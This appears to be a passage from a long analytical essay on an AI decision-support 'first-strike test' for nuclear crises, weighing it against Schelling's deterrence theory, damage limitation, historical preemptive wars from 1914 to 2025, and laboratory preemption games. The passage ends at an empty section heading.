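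The strike on the warning radars raises the adversary's fear and lowers its threshold for striking first. It is a poor threat by Schelling's own standard, which is that the adversary should be able to end the danger by giving way. An adversary facing troops on an island can stay away from it, but one that has lost its radars cannot see an incoming attack even if it withdraws from the disputed border and apologises.

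Elbridge Colby, whom the essay *The Incompleteness Theorem* identifies as the US Undersecretary of War for Policy, is much more willing than most supporters of the test to contemplate using nuclear weapons. In his chapter of the 2013 collection he edited with Gerson, he warned that if nobody would ever use nuclear weapons first, conventional wars would become safer to start. He wanted the United States to be able to make small nuclear strikes in defence of vital interests. But he also wanted its main rivals to feel sure that their forces would survive, and suggested keeping such strikes away from command centres, warning facilities and the bases of strategic forces. The first-strike test would also flag strikes on those targets most strongly.

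But the two kinds of fear can't be separated completely. Some of the chance in Schelling's threat comes from having forces on alert, when each side is readier to act quickly because it thinks the other may strike first. The test measures this pressure. Removing all of it would make a crisis safer but would also weaken the threat.

### The protection of allies

Davis called the general problem the Devil's Dilemma. NATO's members believed that the Soviet Union had stronger conventional forces, so they relied partly on the possibility that the United States would use nuclear weapons first. Strategists call this extended deterrence, which means using one's own nuclear weapons to protect someone else. If greater stability made an American first strike implausible, Soviet leaders might have less reason to fear invading Western Europe.

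He illustrated the logic with two imaginary countries. Country A has no nuclear weapons and must do whatever the heavily armed Country B wants. Neither has any reason to strike first, so the situation is perfectly stable but very bad for A. If A acquires a few nuclear weapons, enough to threaten B's survival, the situation becomes less stable. That instability may deter B from invading, because A might use the weapons even though doing so would be suicidal.

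Even so, Davis concluded that the tension between stability and the defence of allies had been "substantially exaggerated". He thought an aggressor would care more about whether the defender was willing to attack its homeland than about the size of the attack or whether it hit missile silos. Threatening naval bases or the electricity grid would therefore coerce an aggressor about as well as threatening a limited attack on its missiles. He also expected that a government in desperate trouble could revive a nuclear threat almost at once but could not quickly repair vulnerable forces and command links. Many measures that improve stability, such as ensuring that one's own government could keep functioning after an attack, do not weaken deterrence.

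This suggests that the flag could help a leader defend an ally. If two options would show the same resolve, the adviser can steer the leader towards the one that leaves the adversary's nuclear forces alone. But an option such as a strike on the electricity grid can kill thousands of civilians without drawing a flag, so the leader would need other rules as well.

The conclusion is weaker once a war has begun. Davis thought that modest instability was enough to make the superpowers avoid crises, but that forcing an end to a large conventional war might take far more instability, which he considered unacceptably dangerous. The test would then flag the moves that a losing government most wanted to make.

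He saw a more serious conflict in deterring attacks on the United States itself. Plans to quickly destroy an enemy's leaders, command systems and nuclear weapons make retaliation more frightening. But those targets are easier to hit in a first strike, so a military that considers hitting them a requirement may conclude in a crisis that it has to strike first. Davis wanted both superpowers to review such plans.

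He described his overall judgment as subjective. It also assumed that neither side was close to being able to disarm the other, which was reasonable for the United States and the Soviet Union in 1989 but is much less so for a confrontation between a large nuclear power and a country with a few dozen warheads. The weaker country could have good reason to fear even a small attack, and the stronger country's promises to its allies might depend on its ability to launch one.

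### Saving lives if deterrence fails

Damage limitation means reducing the harm a nuclear war would do to one's own country, by destroying enemy weapons before they are used, shooting them down or sheltering the population. Wohlstetter, whose study had shown how vulnerable American bombers were, also defended this policy. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) argued that even a very good deterrent could not rule out war by accident or miscalculation, and that the better the deterrent, the more likely any war that did occur would be an accident.

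Wohlstetter and Rowen considered a war that the Soviet Union might start in 1963 through a miscalculation. Without preparations, the war might kill 160 million Americans. With better-protected American strategic forces, a modest ability to attack Soviet weapons on the ground, and air defences that could survive a missile attack, the number might fall to about 60 million. Fallout shelters might bring it down to 30 million. Wohlstetter and Rowen pointed out that the difference between 60 and 160 million dead was 100 million lives, though some readers might see little difference between the two disasters.

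They also expected political advantages, since a country that could reduce its own losses would make more believable threats to retaliate and have a better bargaining position for ending a war. Colin Gray, a British-born strategist who advised the American government, applied the same reasoning to allies. According to Payne (2020), in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arm Control*, Gray thought that the Soviet Union would hardly believe an American promise to use nuclear weapons for an ally while American cities had no protection against retaliation. Gray's article *Nuclear strategy* warned that if deterrence failed, a president without a plan would have to surrender or fight on without a clear strategy. The idea still has supporters. Lonsdale, in *The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, counts damage limitation among five reasons for a strategy of fighting a nuclear war, and judges that American policy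 in 2018 moved towards such a strategy without fully adopting it.

The first-strike test would flag almost every crisis move that serves damage limitation. Hunting the adversary's submarines or mobile launchers directly reduces what the adversary could save by waiting. The test would probably flag even an order to move city dwellers into shelters, because a government might give the same order just before attacking. Sheltering harms nobody and could save tens of millions of lives if war came.

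Wohlstetter and Rowen conceded that any attempt to contain the catastrophe also "in some degree, invites it", because an enemy that can do less damage is less sure that it can deter an attack. They considered the extra danger tolerable because they thought the Soviet Union could kill 40 or 50 million Americans even if the United States struck first, a loss no American government would accept lightly.

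Their figures imply a limit on how much extra danger is worth accepting. If the preparations reduce American deaths in a war from 160 million to 60 million, they save American lives on average as long as they multiply the chance of war by less than about 2.7. A rise from 1 percent to 2 percent would be worth it, but a rise to 3 percent would not. If another 100 million people would die elsewhere with or without the preparations, counting them lowers the limit to about 1.6. Nobody can estimate the chance of nuclear war accurately enough to tell whether a policy would stay below such a limit.

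The estimates were preliminary and concerned a war in which the Soviet Union attacked clumsily and still depended heavily on bombers. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S. and Russian Nuclear Concepts, Past and Present* reports the opposing view, known as the nuclear revolution, which holds that once a country can retaliate devastatingly after absorbing a first strike, trying to prevail in a nuclear war is "pointless, expensive, and dangerous". Those who hold this view also think allies are fairly well protected without such efforts.

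Damage limitation is hard to defend against this criticism because the more lives it would save, the more reason the adversary has to fear an attack, and there is little reason to pursue it if it would save few. The argument for it is stronger in peacetime, when an adversary has years to adjust to new defences and make its own forces less vulnerable. During a crisis, the adversary may have only hours to decide what a sudden submarine hunt means.

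### Rewarding a rival for being vulnerable

The test also seems to reward carelessness, because it flags more of a country's options when the rival's missiles are exposed than when the rival has protected them.

Suppose the home side wants to bomb an airfield that supports the border fighting. If the airfield has no connection with nuclear weapons, the attack might raise the adversary's estimate only from 0.05 to 0.10, and the margin would fall by 0.05. If the adversary had moved some of its warheads to a depot beside the runway, however, the attack might lower S from −100 to −120 and raise the estimate to 0.25. The threshold would then be 0.60, and the margin would fall from 0.70 to 0.35. The adversary could therefore make an ordinary military target draw a strong warning by moving a few truckloads of warheads.

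Keeping warheads at an airfield is a risky way to protect it, however. Exposed weapons are easier to destroy, and their owner must decide within minutes whether each alarm is real. Few governments would accept those risks just to influence an opponent's software. The warning would also be accurate, because the warheads would make bombing the airfield more dangerous, whoever was to blame for putting them there.

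But this reply is weaker against tricks that are easier to carry out. Placing conventional and nuclear units together may take little effort, and a government may do it for ordinary reasons. Declaring a policy of launching at the first sign of attack is even easier, and an analyst who believed the declaration would score the adversary as closer to striking. Davis thought it unwise to grant an opponent sanctuaries when the opponent grants none, although he also warned that plans to hunt mobile missiles create an unintended incentive to strike first.

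The home side could announce in peacetime that storing warheads beside an airfield would not protect the airfield. That would remove some of the reward for storing them there, but the adversary would also learn that the warheads may come under attack.

### A flag is not a veto

Most of these objections apply more strongly to software that blocks dangerous options than to software that warns about them. A veto would commit the home side never to raise the risk beyond a fixed point, and an adversary that learned the rule would know which threats to ignore. Schelling imagined a box that could start a war at random at any moment until the enemy complied, and thought it would be effective because nobody could stop it. A veto would have the opposite effect, because it would commit the home side to restraint and nobody could withdraw that commitment in time.

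With a flag, the leader can still send troops to the island. A leader who means to create a shared risk also needs some idea of how large it is, which the flag is meant to provide. The display should show separately how much of the fall in the margin comes from the adversary's fear and how much from its weapons becoming less safe. Someone using Schelling's tactic might intend the first effect but would rarely have a reason to want the second.

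A flag can work as a veto in practice. If the software ranks flagged options last, or leaves them off a short list, a tired president may never consider them. An official who expects an inquiry may not want a record showing that he ignored a warning. Then the rival with warheads beside its runway is protected after all, and the ally has reason to worry. A flag can also be too weak. If it appears on every forceful option, as it may in a severe crisis, leaders could learn to dismiss it just before it matters most.

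The developer can limit both problems by showing flagged options in their normal place, along with what each is meant to deter and any less dangerous option that might also deter it. But the software would then have to estimate how well a threat will work, which is at least as hard as estimating how much it will frighten the adversary.

### What divides the two sides

Supporters of the test and defenders of risky deterrence disagree mainly about whether a government can control a risk it has raised and whether the adversary thinks about nuclear weapons as the theory assumes.

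Schelling's tactic needs a danger that is real enough to frighten the adversary but small enough to bear. He described the brink of war as an uneven slope, where nobody can be sure how much the next step adds to the risk. In his 1958 model, where each side's fear feeds the other's, a government that intends to create a 5 percent risk could end up with about 6.7 percent if the two sides react weakly to each other and about 26 percent if they react strongly. Suppose the island is worth 10 to the home side and all-out war would mean a loss of 100. The smaller risk is worth running and the larger one is not, but the home side can't know beforehand which one it is creating.

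Defenders of risky deterrence can point out that governments have raised the danger many times without a nuclear war, and that preemptive wars have been rare. But Schelling himself compared such risks to Russian roulette, and surviving one turn doesn't show that the game is safe. On the other hand, Davis suggested that if people came to think nuclear war almost impossible, governments might become complacent and provoke one another more freely, raising the real danger. He presented this as plausible but offered no data.

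Gray objected most deeply to the idea that Soviet leaders would weigh nuclear war as Americans did, as Payne recounts in a tribute to him. He thought that a country's history and culture shaped what its leaders feared. A Carnegie Endowment (2013) study gives this some support. It describes a debate among Chinese writers over whether strategic stability applies to relations with the United States, since many of them think the concept requires a balance of power that does not exist.

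This argument against the test is weaker than it seems, because a government doesn't have to accept an American theory to fear losing its missiles. Gray's doubts also apply to his own case, since a planner who can't predict what will make an adversary panic can't be confident about what will make it back down. He expected missile defences to make American promises more believable, which also assumes something about how Soviet leaders judged those promises.

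His objection is stronger where the adversary fears something that the test doesn't measure. According to the same Carnegie Endowment study, Russia's 2010 military doctrine put attempts to destabilise particular countries or regions, or to weaken strategic stability, second on its list of military threats. Leaders who take that view might see foreign support for protests in a neighbouring country as the start of an attack. An adviser that considered only the vulnerability of missiles and radars would recommend such support without flagging it as dangerous.

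## The historical record: how often fear of being struck first has led to war

Few governments have started a war because they thought the other side was about to attack. The best-known evidence is a count by the political scientist Dan Reiter in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995). Reiter called a war preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. Of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, he found three that fit: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967.

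His explanation was mainly political. A government that attacks first looks like the aggressor and may lose its allies' support, so it often waits even when it sees a military advantage in going first. Israel waited on 6 October 1973. Its intelligence service had concluded that Egypt and Syria would attack that day, and the chief of staff wanted to bomb Syria first. Golda Meir, the prime minister, refused, largely because she thought Israel would lose American help if it struck first.

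*Striking First* (2003), an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, accepts Reiter's count but explains it differently. It argues that governments can rarely tell whether a rival is mobilizing to attack or only taking precautions, and that this doubt discourages them from striking first. If that is right, the past may be a poor guide to what would follow a strike on warning radars, because such a strike removes some of the doubt. Game Theory 101 notes that bargaining theory also predicts few preemptive wars.

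Three of the 67 wars, or less than 5 percent, were preemptive. This count gives the First World War the same weight as a border war that killed a few thousand soldiers. Preemption would look far more dangerous if wars were weighted by deaths.

### Counting with a wider net

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, got a very different number. He used databases of the 79 major interstate wars from 1816 to 1997 to count those that a state satisfied with the status quo started against a state that wanted to change it. He reasoned that a satisfied state would attack only if it felt threatened. His best estimate is that 29 percent of the wars, or about 23, were preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19 to 33 percent depending on the coding rules. The attackers in these wars had less than half the power of the states they attacked, which he took as a sign of desperation.

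The databases don't record how imminent the attacker thought the danger was, so Lindley could not separate preemption from preventive attack. Comparing his figures with Reiter's count suggests that roughly 20 wars began with an attacker that felt threatened but didn't expect an attack soon, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different lists and rules. *Striking First* likewise calls preventive wars common, at least judging by the reasons attackers gave.

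The first-strike test is built around the fear of being struck first, but fear of decline seems to have started more wars. An analyst using the test will miss this more common motive if the payoffs leave out the adversary's fear of decline.

Schelling's version of preemption, in which each side fears the other's fear, has even less historical support. In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, lecture notes for an MIT course, Van Evera says that it almost never happens, and suggests that governments seldom see themselves as threats and so seldom expect others to fear them. This counts against the models in which fear builds up on both sides, but it also supports using the flag. If leaders tend to overlook the fear they cause, a warning about it would tell them something they are unlikely to think of themselves.

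### July 1914

On 23 July 1914, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum with a 48-hour limit. Russia, Serbia's protector, ordered secret military preparations on 25 July, before the deadline, and general mobilization on 30 July. Sergei Sazonov, Russia's foreign minister, feared that if Russia waited, Germany would complete its own preparations in secret. False or exaggerated reports of German mobilization added to the alarm. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August.

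Germany's war plan made mobilization unusually dangerous. To invade France through Belgium, the army had to seize the fortresses at Liège by surprise as soon as mobilization began. The planners kept this secret even from Germany's civilian leaders, and the Russians didn't know of it either, so a government could start a war while believing it was taking a precaution.

Russia's mobilization is the strongest historical example in favor of the first-strike test. It killed nobody, so a size test would have passed it, while the first-strike test would have flagged it. But flagging it would have required knowing the secret about Liège. Without that, a Russian adviser would have recognized that mobilizing would frighten Germany but still badly underestimated the danger.

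Fear of an imminent attack explains Russia's decision better than Germany's. Van Evera's notes list the Russian and French preparations as preemptive, and Germany's war against Russia as preventive, because German leaders expected Russia to grow stronger. In December 1912, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, had told the Kaiser that he thought war was unavoidable and should come soon. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders wanted a war and used the crisis to get one. The American historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued that Russia's leaders understood that mobilizing would probably lead to war, and so did not stumble into it.

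If Fischer was right, a Russian decision to wait might have delayed the war without preventing it. Russia still had reason to wait, because Britain and the Kaiser had both taken up the idea that Austria should occupy Belgrade, the Serbian capital, and stop there. Russia's mobilization cut off talks on that proposal. Even a modest belief that moving first brings an advantage can do this kind of harm, because it limits the time for diplomacy.

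### Korea in the autumn of 1950

American-led United Nations forces crossed into North Korea on 7 October 1950 and drove towards the Chinese border. Their commander, General Douglas MacArthur, sent them north in two columns separated by a mountain range, along roads that were hard to defend. Mao Zedong had planned to take up defensive positions and attack perhaps six months later. In mid-October, he decided instead to draw MacArthur's troops further north and attack them by surprise.

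China had openly warned the United States to stay out of North Korea, but its warnings almost ceased after 13 October. Chinese units fought the advancing troops for about two weeks, broke off on 7 November and disappeared into the mountains. On 21 November they released 27 wounded American prisoners with a friendly wave, and on 26 November they attacked in force.

The first-strike test would have flagged MacArthur's advance, and the Americans were the side that needed the warning. The advance gave China's leaders more reason to expect an attack on their own country, which raised q. It also exposed the American columns, which raised F, the value of striking an opponent who was still waiting.

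But an adviser that estimated China's fear from China's behavior would have got the trend backwards, because the warnings stopped and the fighting died down just as the attack was becoming more likely. A system that lowered its estimate in mid-October would have withdrawn its flag at the worst moment. Van Evera lists this kind of concealment among the main dangers of a first-move advantage, since a state that hopes to gain surprise has to look weak and harmless. An adversary's visible conduct may therefore reveal less about its incentive to strike first as that incentive grows.

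Scholars disagree about whether China's attack was preemptive. *Striking First* concludes that China's fear of an American attack was almost certainly mistaken, but a mistaken fear can still lead to a preemptive war, so this does not refute Reiter's label. *Putin's Preventive War*, an article on the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, instead classifies the intervention as a preventive war, because China wanted to stop the United States from unifying Korea and stationing troops on China's border. Chen Jian, a historian who used Chinese sources, found that Mao also wanted to drive the Americans out of the whole peninsula and use the war to rally Chinese society behind the revolution.

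If Chen is right, stopping the advance short of the border might not have prevented the war, but offering to leave North Korea altogether might have. Truman had little reason to offer that without knowing how strong the Chinese force was, and China could not reveal its strength without losing the advantage of surprise.

### Israel in June 1967

The 1967 war comes closest to the strike-threshold formula. Egypt sent troops into the Sinai on 14 May and then closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israeli commanders believed that their air force could cripple Egypt's if it struck first, and that Israel would suffer terribly if Egypt did. Moshe Dayan, the defense minister, made nearly the same argument to the cabinet. On 5 June, Israel destroyed about two-thirds of the Egyptian air force in its first strike and lost about a tenth of its smaller force.

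*Striking First* regards the Six-Day War of 1967 as the only preemptive war that was clearly justified. But one of its reasons has little to do with an imminent attack. Israel had called up its reservists to match the Arab armies, and keeping them from their civilian jobs for long risked economic collapse. Each day of waiting therefore made peace less valuable to Israel, whatever Egypt intended. This motive is closer to a preventive one, and Israel also feared attack and was attracted by the prospect of an easy victory.

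Some Israelis who took part in the decision later questioned whether Egypt had intended to attack. Yitzhak Rabin, the chief of staff in 1967, said the following year that he didn't believe President Nasser had wanted war. Menachem Begin, who joined the cabinet just before Israel attacked, said as prime minister in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was about to strike. But the historian Michael Oren has described an Egyptian plan for a first strike in late May, which Nasser called off. So Israel's leaders could have had good reason to fear an attack and still been wrong about when, or whether, it was coming.

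The case also shows that the score depends on whose estimates it uses. Egyptian air force officers thought that an Israeli first strike would destroy at most 20 percent of their aircraft. An AI adviser in Cairo using that figure would have greatly underestimated Israel's incentive to strike first, and might have passed the troop movement with a mild warning or none. Better software would not have corrected the error, because Israel had kept its plan secret.

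### Wars that didn't happen

Reiter started with wars and counted how many were preemptive. Judging the first-strike test would require a list of crises in which a state's first-strike incentive rose, and a count of how many ended in an attack. No such list exists. Lindley's databases cover about 2,300 disputes in which a state threatened, displayed or used force, but they don't record how much safer or more exposed each side's forces became. Many of the disputes were too minor to be much of a guide to a nuclear crisis.

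The historical record also can't show what would have happened if leaders had made the moves they considered and rejected. If a president decides not to attack a radar because the attack might cause a panic, nobody learns whether it would have. The small number of preemptive wars has at least three possible explanations, and each has different implications for the test's false alarms.

One explanation is that the pressure to strike first is weak, or that something else usually outweighs it. Besides the political costs Reiter describes, moral reluctance may play a part. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the US Defense Department, suggests this is the main reason the United States never attacked the Soviet Union while it alone had atomic weapons. *Striking First* adds that officials not far below the top seriously considered preventive attacks on the Soviet Union and later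 China. If so, nearly every flag would be a false alarm, because the adversary would have held back anyway.

False alarms can be harmful. In 1941, Stalin left his border fortifications unmanned to avoid provoking Germany, and Hitler invaded anyway. An adviser that treated every defensive move as a provocation could have encouraged the same mistake. A book chapter from the Hoover Institution makes a similar argument about Taiwan, calling accidental war a myth and warning that steps meant to avoid provoking Beijing could make Xi Jinping more optimistic about what a war would achieve.

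The second explanation is that leaders already avoid the moves that create pressure to strike first. In that case, preemptive wars are rare partly because people already apply something like the test informally. Few flags would be wrong about the danger, but many would appear on options that an experienced staff would have dropped anyway. The flag would add most where this habit is missing, for example with a new government or with software that proposes attacks no staff officer would have suggested. The historical rate of preemptive war is almost no help in predicting how such software's advice would turn out.

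The third explanation is that survivable forces, which both superpowers were building by the 1960s, removed most of the pressure to strike first. If so, a well-informed adviser would issue few flags against an adversary with secure forces, and many flags would suggest that it had misjudged those forces. The American-Soviet experience would be much less reassuring about a country with a few dozen exposed missiles.

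The test could be useful even if nearly all its flags were false alarms. Suppose a flagged option leads to a nuclear first strike once in 1,000 times, and an unflagged one once in 100,000. Then 999 out of 1,000 flags are false alarms, yet flagged options are 100 times as dangerous as unflagged ones. If the war would kill 50 million people, choosing a flagged option means 50,000 expected deaths. A president might reasonably give up a good deal to avoid that if the adviser could tell the two groups apart, but the historical record isn't enough to establish that it could.

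### Attacks on Russian radars and bombers

The war in Ukraine has included attacks of the kind the test is meant to catch. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar near Armavir, in southern Russia. American officials worried that Russia might see the attack as a threat to its nuclear deterrent, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

In a larger attack on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched more than 100 small drones, which it had smuggled into Russia in trucks, at air bases that housed long-range bombers, including a base in Siberia. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials thought the number was nearer 20, with about half of those destroyed. The bombers can carry nuclear weapons, though Russia had been using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine. Under Russia's published nuclear policy, attacks that would disrupt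 its nuclear retaliation are possible grounds for using nuclear weapons. In the following days, Russia replied with heavy conventional missile and drone attacks.

Read literally, the first-strike test flags Ukraine's June drone attack, because Russia lost weapons it could have used to retaliate. But the attack probably changed Russia's incentive to strike first very little, since most Russian warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines, which the drones did not touch. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so Russia could not have prevented a nuclear attack by striking Ukraine first. The danger would have come from Russia believing that the United States was behind the operation and was preparing something worse.

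With the numbers from the worked case, a small loss of bombers might lower S from −100 to −102, and a little extra suspicion might raise the estimated chance of attack from 0.05 to 0.08. The threshold would fall from 0.75 to 0.73 and the margin from 0.70 to 0.65. That drop in the margin is within the tolerance of 0.10, so the test would have passed the attack. If Russia's leaders had put the chance at 0.20, the margin would have been 0.53 and the test would have flagged the attack. Both margins are consistent with the absence of a nuclear strike, because the adversary still does better by waiting.

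These attacks are evidence against the cruder rule that any attack on nuclear-capable forces will bring nuclear retaliation. They are weaker evidence about a crisis between two nuclear powers in which one side's conventional attack could be the start of a nuclear one.

### Israel's attack on Iran

On 13 June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists, and its officials called the operation preemptive. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran could produce a nuclear weapon within a year, perhaps within a few months. The director of US national intelligence had told Congress in March that American agencies did not believe Iran was building one. Even by Netanyahu's account, the main danger was a weapon Iran did not yet have, so in the terms used here the attack was mainly preventive. However, Israel and Iran had attacked each other directly in 2024, and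 Israeli leaders also feared Iran's missiles.

Governments have an incentive to call their wars "preemptive". *Striking First* argues that preemption is legitimate in principle, that preventive war is almost always a bad choice, and that the George W. Bush administration blurred the two to justify invading Iraq. A researcher who classified wars by the attackers' own labels would count many more preemptive wars than Reiter did.

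An adviser in Tehran could easily have missed the danger. Enriching more uranium does not make an Iranian attack tomorrow more likely or Israel's weapons more vulnerable, so an adviser that scored only those two things would not flag the option. To catch the danger, it would have to lower W to reflect how much worse Israel expected its position to become. Since preventive attacks seem to outnumber preemptive ones, missed dangers of this kind may be a bigger problem for the test than false alarms.

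### Why the record cannot set a tolerance

Choosing the worked case's tolerance of 0.10 from experience would require knowing how often falls in the margin of different sizes have led to a nuclear first strike. No nuclear power has ever launched one against another, so the count is zero for falls of every size and gives no basis for choosing a tolerance.

A run of successes also rules out less than it seems to. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear powers have been through 30 severe crises, each with the same risk.

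| Risk of a nuclear first strike in each crisis | Chance of none in 30 crises |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 97 percent |
| 1 percent | 74 percent |
| 5 percent | 21 percent |
| 10 percent | 4 percent |

Thirty safe outcomes make a 10 percent risk hard to believe, but they barely distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100, a difference that could decide whether a given military gain is worth the danger. If options just inside the tolerance carried a 1 percent risk and options just outside it carried 2 percent, detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards would take about 2,300 crises of each kind.

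Conventional wars are more numerous, but their record is also hard to interpret. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) tested whether the relative scarcity of large wars after 1940 shows that the world has become safer. It compared the real record with histories simulated by a simple model in which the risk of war never changes. Long quiet periods were common in the simulations. The model gives a 43 percent chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. At that rate, 80 years without one would happen about 64 percent of the time. The long peace may still have causes, such as nuclear deterrence, but its length alone cannot prove that they are working.

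The preemptive wars are too few and too disputed to give a reliable rate. Counting China's 1950 attack as preventive cuts Reiter's list from three wars to two, and also accepting Fischer's view of 1914 leaves only the war of 1967. None of the three began with a nuclear strike, and the attackers believed that they could fight and win, or at least survive. A leader deciding whether to start a nuclear war would face much greater losses and might have only minutes to decide, so it isn't clear whether the rate for conventional wars is too high or too low for the crises the test is meant for.

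## Experiments and war games with people

Experiments can partly make up for the shortage of real cases. Researchers give hundreds of people a choice between striking first and waiting, vary one feature of the choice, and count how many attack. Psychologists and economists have run such experiments with small sums of money, and security scholars have run them with invented nuclear crises. Most of these experiments involve no AI.

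### The red button

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) describes a game designed to test whether people attack out of fear alone. Two strangers at separate computers each have 1,500 yen and 60 seconds to decide whether to press a red button. If neither presses, both keep all their money. Otherwise, whoever presses first pays 100 yen, and the other player loses 1,000 yen and can no longer strike back. Nobody makes money by pressing, so a player who felt safe and wished the other no harm would not press.

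| Your payoff in yen | Other player waits | Other player presses |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 1,500 | 500 |
| You press | 1,400 | 950 on average |

The 950 is based on the assumption that the two players are equally fast, so each has an even chance of pressing first. The strike threshold is then 100 / (100 + 450), or about 0.18. A player who cares only about money should press if he thinks there is more than an 18 percent chance that the other will.

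In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017) found that almost half of the players pressed a button to attack. In another condition, only one player in each pair had a working button and so had nothing to fear, and 1 of 26 pressed it. This suggests that most of the attackers were afraid and very few were spiteful. Their fear was also partly self-fulfilling, because if half the players press, pressing earns 1,175 yen on average and waiting earns 1,000.

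For their 2017 study, Mifune and colleagues ran the game again with 176 students at Hokkaido University. Each student started with 1,000 yen, and an attack cost the victim 500, which raises the threshold to 0.33. Of these students, 19 percent pressed, compared with about 30 percent in the most similar part of the earlier study. The formula predicts a drop, although the two studies used different people. With 19 percent pressing, a player earned about 904 yen on average by waiting and about 861 by pressing, so this time players who pressed out of fear lost money.

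The absence of spite is less certain. In *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, a later study of the same game, 57 percent of people pressed the button when both players could, and 32 percent did when only they could. Fear still made a large difference, but some of those who attacked with nothing to fear may have been spiteful. Others may have pressed the button only because it was available.

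Some versions add a blue button. In *War or Peace?* (Jing, Gries and colleagues, 2017), pressing it costs both players the same small amount, so a frightened player can protect himself without ruining the other. When *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* offered a blue button to players who could both attack, 46 percent chose it and only 13 percent chose the red one. In total, 59 percent pressed a button, almost the same as before. The milder option redirected most of the attacks but didn't make people calmer. This is some evidence for showing a commander a less threatening alternative beside a flagged option, though a real crisis may not offer one that protects as well.

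Jing and colleagues also tested whether nationality and news affect the decision. They had 320 American, Chinese and Japanese students play against opponents identified only by a national flag. An American who pressed first kept 12 of his 14 dollars, and his opponent got nothing. Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and Americans more often than they attacked their compatriots, and students who saw relations between two countries as more competitive attacked more. In a second experiment, 127 American adults watched real CNN interviews about economic ties with China. Those who saw a positive account attacked Chinese opponents less often, and those who saw a negative one attacked them more. The payoffs were the same for both groups, so the interviews must have changed what the players believed or felt.

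### Weapons, secrecy and trade

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs of players earn money over many rounds, during which either could press a red button to wipe out the other's earnings. The button always works and its victim can never retaliate, so in that respect it resembles an attack on a country whose whole nuclear force is exposed. They found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust reduced the attacks considerably. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) added weapons to the game in *Arms Races and Conflict*, and up to 80 percent of players struck.

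In the version with weapons, 228 students at Monash University in Australia played in fixed pairs. In each of 12 rounds, a player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from a lottery and could buy one rocket for a dollar. In any of those rounds, or in a final 13th, he could also pay 1.50 dollars to strike, which never earned him any money. If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost all his lottery winnings so far and 90 percent of any future ones. If the two had equal numbers, both suffered these losses, and if the striker had fewer, only he did.

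| Version | Pairs | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|---|
| Both start with no rockets and see each other's total | 29 | 45 percent |
| Neither can see the other's total | 29 | 10 percent |
| One starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70 percent |
| One starts half a rocket ahead, and the two can trade | 26 | 27 percent |

In the basic version, nobody struck while the two sides were level, when a strike would have ruined both. In 12 pairs, both players bought a rocket every round and stayed level to the end. In the other 17, one player got ahead. Thirteen of those pairs ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as the lead appeared. This is the clearest laboratory support for survivable forces.

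A larger lead was less dangerous than a small one. When one player started half a rocket ahead, 15 of the 21 strikes came while the gap was still half a rocket, and seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A player far ahead could wait with less risk, as the much stronger state can in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model.

Trade let each pair divide seven dollars every round if they agreed on the split, and a strike ended this income. In the strike-threshold formula, trade raises the threshold by raising W, the value of peace.

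Hiding the rocket totals had the largest effect, apparently because no player could be sure a strike would work. In 16 pairs, one player was ahead without knowing it, and nobody in these pairs struck. The loss of nuclear inspections might therefore restrain an attacker, although it also makes an adversary's fear harder to estimate. But the students had no reason to think they knew the hidden number, while a government may trust poor intelligence.

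Not all of these strikes fit the definition of preemption. The player with fewer rockets could not attack successfully, so when the player with more rockets struck, it was usually to remove a future threat, which is closer to a preventive attack. Three strikes in the basic version came in the final round, when no future threat remained.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, studied the fear of decline separately. In their game, a declining player and a rising one bargain over a prize worth 1, then over another worth 1. Only the declining player can start a war, and the winner takes both prizes. Suppose he has an 80 percent chance of winning now and war would cost him 0.3. Fighting is worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.3, which is more than the first prize, and he can't trust promises about the second, so in theory he must fight. If war costs 0.7, fighting is worth 0.9, and a generous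 enough offer can prevent war. The students who played the game followed this logic only loosely. There were fewer wars when they could send messages or played the same partner repeatedly, and almost none when war was costly and the rising player offered as much as possible at the start. A telephone call between leaders may therefore help prevent wars caused by fear of decline, a motive that the first-strike test largely misses.

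Laboratory games are good for showing what a change in the rules does, because everything else stays the same. But their attack rates are weak evidence of how governments would behave, because most of the players were students, and they risked only money that the experimenter had just given them. Even *Vasopressin enhances human preemptive strike in both males and females*, a hormone experiment with larger stakes, gave each player only 3,000 yen (about 27 dollars) to play with. Nobody knows whether having millions of lives at stake would make people more careful or more frightened.

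Governments also decide in groups. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) found that groups of three facing one person attacked most often. They had expected that facing a group would frighten people into attacking.

### When the command links are vulnerable

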